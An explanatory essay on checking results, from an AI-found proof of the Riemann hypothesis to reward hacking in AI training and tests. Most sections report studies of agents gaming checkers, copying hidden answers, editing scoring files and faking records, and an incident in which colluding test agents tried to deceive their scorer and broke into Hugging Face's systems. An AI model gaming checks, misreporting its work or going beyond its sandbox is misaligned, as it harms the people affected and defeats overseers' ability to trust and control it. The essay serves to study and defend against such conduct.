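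The proof is 17 million lines long. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need 34,000 hours to read it, or about 17 years of full-time work. The programs let mathematicians trust the result without reading the proof, but that does not mean they understand it. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told reporters that he was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and said that no human yet fully understood it.

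The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said that the prize rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that "we haven't decided" whether to pay, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. Two more years of waiting would add little assurance that the proof is correct, so the institute's case for waiting now rests mainly on its other goal, understanding.

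### Checking the statement first

Formal proof is much less vulnerable to several problems that affect other contests. A proof found after 10,000 failed attempts is still valid, whereas repeated attempts inflate results on a leaderboard. Copying someone else's proof raises a question of credit but doesn't affect whether the theorem is true. Tampering remains possible in principle, though anyone can run a separate checker on a clean copy.

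The wording of the statement is therefore the main thing left to check. Checking it takes far less reading than checking the proof, but it requires someone who understands both the mathematics and the definitions in the code. A sponsor should have such a person write the statement, publish it before solvers begin, and test it against simple cases.

The sponsor should also give AI systems a few days to prove or disprove the statement before offering any money. If one succeeds within hours on a problem that experts consider very hard, the sponsor should check the statement for a missing condition. This test would probably have exposed the mistake in problem 124. It would not have helped with Navier–Stokes, where the statement was hard as written and the dispute is over whether it was the right statement to pose.

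## When the check trains or tests an AI system

The Clay Mathematics Institute can take years to judge a solution because it has only seven prizes to award. A developer training an AI system may need millions of judgments, so a program has to make nearly all of them.

In *reinforcement learning*, an AI system attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, and a training program adjusts the system to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers call the score the reward. It resembles a prize awarded repeatedly, except that training uses it to change the solver directly instead of only giving the solver a reason to act. A method that earns the reward can therefore become more common even if the system doesn't want the reward or know about it.

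### How an exploit spreads in training

Suppose a system uses either an honest method, which passes the check with probability p, or an exploit, which passes with probability m. In a simplified model of training, each update multiplies the odds that the system uses the exploit by

e^(η(m − p))

where η sets the size of the update. If the exploit passes 90 percent of the time, honest work passes 20 percent of the time and η is 0.1, the odds grow by about 7 percent per update. A system that starts by using the exploit in one attempt out of 1,000 will use it half the time after about 100 updates. If a better checker cuts the exploit's success rate to 45 percent, this takes about 280 updates instead. The exploit dies out only if it earns less than honest work.

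The developer can also subtract reward for every exploit that the checker catches. With a penalty of half a reward, the exploit that passes 45 percent of the time would earn 0.175 on average, less than the 0.2 for honest work, so it would become rarer. But if the system has also tried an exploit that the checker never catches, the penalty won't affect that exploit, and training will favour it.

Impossible tasks are the worst case because honest work on them earns nothing. Without a penalty for exploits, training will make any exploit that ever succeeds more common. Developers can set impossible tasks by accident. OpenAI reports that in May 2026 one of its training tasks depended on online files that the agent could not access. The agent tried to reach the internet by breaking into software that OpenAI had provided for another purpose.

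In another training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. The agent found a way to reach the hidden library and copied it into its answer. The copy earned a reward, which reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI later reviewed its records and found that cheating of this general kind had increased over the training runs of the models behind the Hugging Face attack.

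### What carries over from contests

Misaimed criteria, leaks, overfitted scores and tampering all occur in training and testing too.

Training involves far more attempts than a contest, though. If an exploit turns up once in 100,000 attempts, a contest with 1,000 entries has about a 1 percent chance of receiving it. A training process with a million attempts will produce it about ten times, and each success makes the next one more likely.

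Penalties that deter people also don't work the same way on AI agents. The leader of the PetFinder fraud lost his title and his job, but an AI agent has neither to lose. The law can punish the company that runs the agent, but this affects the agent only if the company then changes the agent's training or controls.

A contest sponsor who discovers an exploit can disqualify the winner and write a better rule for next time. In training, the exploit has already changed the system by the time anyone discovers it, and the system may try something similar on other tasks. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, cite earlier experiments in which reward hacking learned in training led to other kinds of bad behaviour.

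Developers can't simply penalize every shortcut. OpenAI points out that users often want a model to find an efficient shortcut, which makes it hard to decide which ones to penalize in training.

### Ability and inclination

An agent that doesn't exploit a check may be unable to find an exploit, or may find one and not use it. The best way to measure ability is to tell agents to cheat. Zhong and colleagues told three leading models to pass tests without doing the tasks, and hid the checkers from them. At least one model succeeded on 323 of 1,968 tasks, or 16 percent. A later paper by some of the same researchers reports the same number of successful attacks but counts 409 of 1,860 tasks, or 22 percent, so the share depends on how they count tasks.

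Inclination is harder to measure because the result depends on the task and the instructions. Some of the first figures come from METR's 2025 tests of OpenAI's o3 model. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) reports that METR found reward hacking in 7 of 164 attempts on one set of tasks. That is only about 4 percent, but counting those attempts as successes would have put o3 well above human experts. Zhong and colleagues cite METR's finding of reward hacking in 30.4 percent of o3's runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks.

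CAISI, an AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, found little successful cheating when it searched its own test records in 2025. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini passed 5 of 498 software tasks with code that didn't properly fix the problem. Attempts were much more common. On a set of 40 security tasks, every model tried at least once to take a shortcut by guessing the secret answer, but none succeeded.

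### Agents under pressure to raise a score

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, gave 13 AI agents 34 machine-learning tasks adapted from Kaggle contests. The agents could see the answers to the public test cases but not the private ones. After each of up to 30 rounds, the agent received a user message with its public score and a request for a better one.

Agents exploited the public answers in 403 of 1,326 runs (30 percent), mostly by copying them into the predictions or training on them. This happened on all 34 tasks, and 12 of the 13 agents did it at least once. In a smaller experiment with two of the models, the public score reached 100 percent in all ten runs, while accuracy on private cases stayed near 81 percent. More insistent messages moved the first exploit from about round 20 to round 4.

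Agents that did better on the private data also exploited the answers more often, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds. Stronger agents may be more inclined to cheat or just better at noticing how to, and this study can't separate the two explanations.

When Chen and colleagues added an explicit instruction not to exploit the answers, the exploitation rate fell from 100 percent to 8.3 percent. Many of the agents had apparently taken the request for a higher score literally. A user who asks only for a higher score has set the wrong criterion, so it would be a little unfair to call all 403 of those runs dishonest.

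### Shortcuts that agents could ignore

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, tested whether agents would use a planted shortcut when they could also do honest work. They gave seven agents three kinds of artificial prediction task. In one, the quantity to predict was

(a part that depends on the measurements) + (a fixed offset for each customer) + noise

"Customer" here means any person or device with several records. The same customers appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up each customer's past results and work out the offset. The hidden test contained only new customers, so the lookup was useless there. A program that solved the task as intended would learn only the part of the result that depended on the measurements, and would do about equally well on both tests.

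Overall, AI judges classified 57.1 percent of runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5 percent on the customer task but 16.3 percent on a task with random answers, where the right response was to report that nothing could predict them. The judges might have been wrong about some runs, but a third model from a different developer gave a similar overall rate, 59.5 percent.

Some of this behaviour is defensible. If a company wants predictions about its existing customers, using their past results is good practice, and the basic prompt did not mention validity. But in half of the runs, Prasad and colleagues warned the agents about leaks, duplicates and overlapping customers. The cheating rate in those runs was still 54 percent, 6.2 points lower than without the warning. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24.4 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.3 points.

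This seems to contradict the success of Chen and colleagues' instruction. The difference may be that an agent can easily recognise that it is using the public answers, but might mistake a statistical shortcut for ordinary modelling. Yet six of the seven agents named the shortcut or questioned the method themselves in most of the runs that both judges marked as hacking. Confusion therefore can't explain all of the hacking, and a developer shouldn't assume that a warning will work on a new task.

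Neither study supports a general ranking of developers. In Chen and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's models exploited the answers in 61 percent of runs and Anthropic's in 27 percent. In BaitBench, the two Anthropic models had rates of 76 and 69 percent, compared with 50 percent for GPT-5.4.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test attacked an outside company. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can break into a program through a specified flaw. The agent proves it has done so by retrieving a secret string. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into this way, so many agents had tasks they could not complete honestly.

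OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet. But Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through software they shared. Two of the investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

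Within hours, the agents found a way to produce the secret string for any task. But under their instructions, they would fail if they used any route other than the intended one, and they inferred from a paper about the test that the scorer would read the records of their work. They spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, although according to Wijk and colleagues, it did not read those records.

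Some agents thought that Hugging Face's private data might reveal how the scorer worked. Between 10 and 13 July, about 700 agents joined an attack on the company, using flaws in its systems and login details that people had left exposed online. OpenAI says the agents ran code on parts of Hugging Face's production systems, obtained limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July.

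OpenAI says the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions online, but the outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, conclude that learning how the scorer worked was a more important motive than stealing answers. The investigators' account fits the order of events better, since the agents could already produce the secret strings. But OpenAI also describes agents trying to trick the evaluator, and different agents may have been looking for different things.

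Some agents ran experiments to help other agents cheat, even though doing so was likely to make them fail their own tasks. A person competing for a prize would rarely do that. One OpenAI researcher suggested that the agents might have done this because they were trained to collaborate. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task.

The incident might not have happened if OpenAI had acted on earlier warnings. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were already using shared software to communicate, but on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop it.

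The outside investigation had important limits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The investigators, who took no payment, spent six days at the company and could not question the research model responsible for about 95 percent of the activity. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, to read about 1,300 long records, and acknowledge that it made errors. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important without an explanation.

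They did not study how the behaviour arose in training, so the evidence on that comes from OpenAI. The main model had trained during a period when agents could already use the message system and reach the internet, and cheating had become more common over its training. This fits the idea that rewarded exploits become habits, but it isn't a controlled comparison, because nobody trained the same model without those opportunities.

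OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test to measure the models' full abilities. It says the tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. However, OpenAI measured this reduction after the incident, with its own test. If the behaviour had occurred in one run out of 100, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 100 cases in every million runs.

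### Putting the checker out of reach

The simplest fix is to run the checker where the agent can't change it. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested this in *RewardHackingAgents* with two small models. When an agent could edit the scoring program, it did so in half of the runs. Using a clean copy of the program stopped these edits from affecting the score, though the median run took 25 to 31 percent longer.

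The 50 percent rate may be a poor measure of inclination, because any edit to the scoring file counted as an attempt, including a clumsy one by a weak model. The control runs produced no false alarms, but the control agent made no changes. An agent that makes many legitimate edits would be a harder test.

In tests with scripted attacks, locking the checker stopped every attempt to alter the score but none of the attempts to use the test answers in training. Blocking access to the answers stopped every attempt to train on them but none of the attempts to alter the score. Using both defences together stopped both kinds of attack.

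### One model attacks and another repairs

An isolated checker can still accept a bad answer, so Zhong and colleagues used AI models to search for gaps and fix them:

1. A "hacker" model tries to pass the check without doing the task.
2. If it succeeds, a "fixer" model changes the checker to block the exploit.
3. A "solver" model attempts the task honestly. The change stays only if the solver passes.
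4. The process repeats until the hacker fails or the budget runs out.

They first tried this on KernelBench, which tests kernels, or programs that run on graphics chips. Known exploits had beaten the original checker in 62 percent of attempts. None beat the repaired version, but it also rejected every honest solution. To save time, the team had tested each repair on a single reference program instead of a solver model, and that program didn't use the standard method of submitting a kernel. Another round of repairs raised the pass rate for honest solutions to 98 percent for one model and 92 percent for another, and still blocked all the attacks.

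The results were weaker on Terminal Bench, a more varied set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. A stronger model's success rate in attacks fell from 39 to 17 percent, but its pass rate for honest work also fell, from 76 to 65 percent. In one task, the new checker rejected valid programs because they used a slightly different mathematical method from the reference.

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, improved the method. They isolated the checker first, and tested each repair against a collection of known honest solutions as well as a new attempt. A relatively weak model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did the attacking and repairing. Stronger models then attacked the result. These are the figures for Claude Opus 5 on 102 Terminal Bench tasks:

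| State of the checker | Honest attempts that passed | Successful attacks, checker hidden | Successful attacks, checker visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Isolated | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| After 2 rounds | 92.8% | 18.3% | 76.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 91.8% | 13.1% | 72.9% |
| After 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

A weaker model can therefore make a checker much harder for a stronger one to exploit, with little harm to honest work. But when the checker was visible, the first two rounds of repairs cut the success rate by about 19 points, and the last ten by only about 10. Opus 5 still beat the final checker in most attempts when it could read the code.

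The repeated searches helped because each repair exposed another weakness. In one task, an agent had to fix a bug in Astropy, an astronomy software library. The hacker replaced the tests, then interfered with the function that compared the results, and later made up answers for the specific test cases. Opus 5 cheated successfully in all three attempts against a version that the fixer had repaired only once, but failed in all three after the full series of repairs.

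The weak hacker had to be able to read the checker's code during the repairs to be useful. When it could not, Opus 5's final success rate with the checker visible was 91.2 percent instead of 63.1. Leaving out the tests of honest work lowered the attack success rate further, to 57.5 percent, but only 71.2 percent of honest attempts then passed.

### Hidden tests and audits

Hidden tests catch an agent that copies the public answers, but they may miss one that breaks a rule in a way that improves its real predictions. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored the results on a million flights the agents never saw. Ten of the 312 runs broke the data rules, including the seven that scored highest.

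Some of the best programs had trained on a file that the rules reserved for evaluation, which gave them data from the same year as the hidden test. Most contestants might call that unfair, but the programs were not necessarily useless. The sponsor had to inspect the code to discover the violation. At that rate of rule-breaking, someone who kept the highest-scoring of 50 runs without checking would have about a two in three chance of choosing one that broke the rules.

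Audits can also contain errors. CAISI manually checked every successful cheat it reported, but warns that its AI-based search may have missed others. The records that audits rely on may also be false. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 percent of the agents in their data had faked some record of what they were doing. The fakes they found were small tests and easy to spot, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones.

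A stricter audit may reject many of the programs that existing checkers accept. In *KernelAudit*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) independently audited 716 graphics-chip programs and compared the results with the verdicts of six existing checkers. Among the programs that a checker had accepted and the audit could classify, 52 to 67 percent failed the audit. The sample included examples made for the study, so this is not the failure rate in ordinary use. The checkers also rejected between 5 and 12 percent of the programs that passed the audit.

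Li and colleagues then used each method to select programs for 232 tasks. Their audit approved a program for only 62 tasks, and at most two of those programs were faulty. The existing checkers approved programs for 40 to 90 percent of the tasks, but 15 to 40 percent of those programs were faulty. A developer who needs only a few reliable programs might prefer the strict audit, but a training process that relied on it would lose most of its data, because it would get a verdict on only about a quarter of its tasks.

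### Whether better checks can keep up

On an optimistic view, developers can keep repairing their checks as models improve. Zhong and colleagues argue that a hacker and a system in training from the same generation of models will probably find similar exploits. The developer can also give the hacker more time and let it read the checker's code. On KernelBench, these advantages were enough to stop every test attack by models that could not see the checker.

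The pessimistic view is that the hacker can expose only the exploits it finds, and a stronger solver may find others. Zhong and colleagues accept this limit. Running the loop longer helps, but Zeng and colleagues found that a weak model's repairs leave many gaps for a stronger model that can study the code. They also tested only existing models, so their results don't show how the checks would hold up against a much more capable successor.

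Much of the disagreement depends on whether the solver can learn how the checker works. Zhong and colleagues assume that it normally can't, which would make Opus 5's 12 percent success rate the relevant figure. But the agents in the Hugging Face incident worked extremely hard to find out how their scorer worked, and some developers publish their checkers' code, so it would be safer to plan for the 63 percent figure.

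Even the lower figure may be too high for training, where a system can try the same task thousands of times. Before the repairs, Opus 5 could exploit 295 tasks across the three sets that Zeng and colleagues studied, without seeing the checkers. After the repairs, it failed in all three attempts on 201 of them. This is a substantial improvement, but three failures are weak evidence that no exploit remains. An exploit that works one time in five would fail in all three attempts about half the time, yet a system would soon find it during training.

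Zeng and colleagues have not yet trained a system with the repaired checkers, so it is unknown how much less reward hacking such a system would learn. The best comparison would be to train two copies of the same model, one with the original checkers and one with the repaired ones, then give both new tasks with different exploits. If the copy trained with the repaired checkers cheated less on those tasks, the repairs would have prevented a general habit of cheating as well as blocking particular exploits.

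For some tasks, no change to the checker will be enough. One Terminal Bench task asks an agent to overwrite a file several times so that nobody can recover it. Inside the test environment, the result looks exactly the same as deleting the file. A developer would have to redesign the environment to see the difference, or stop using the task.
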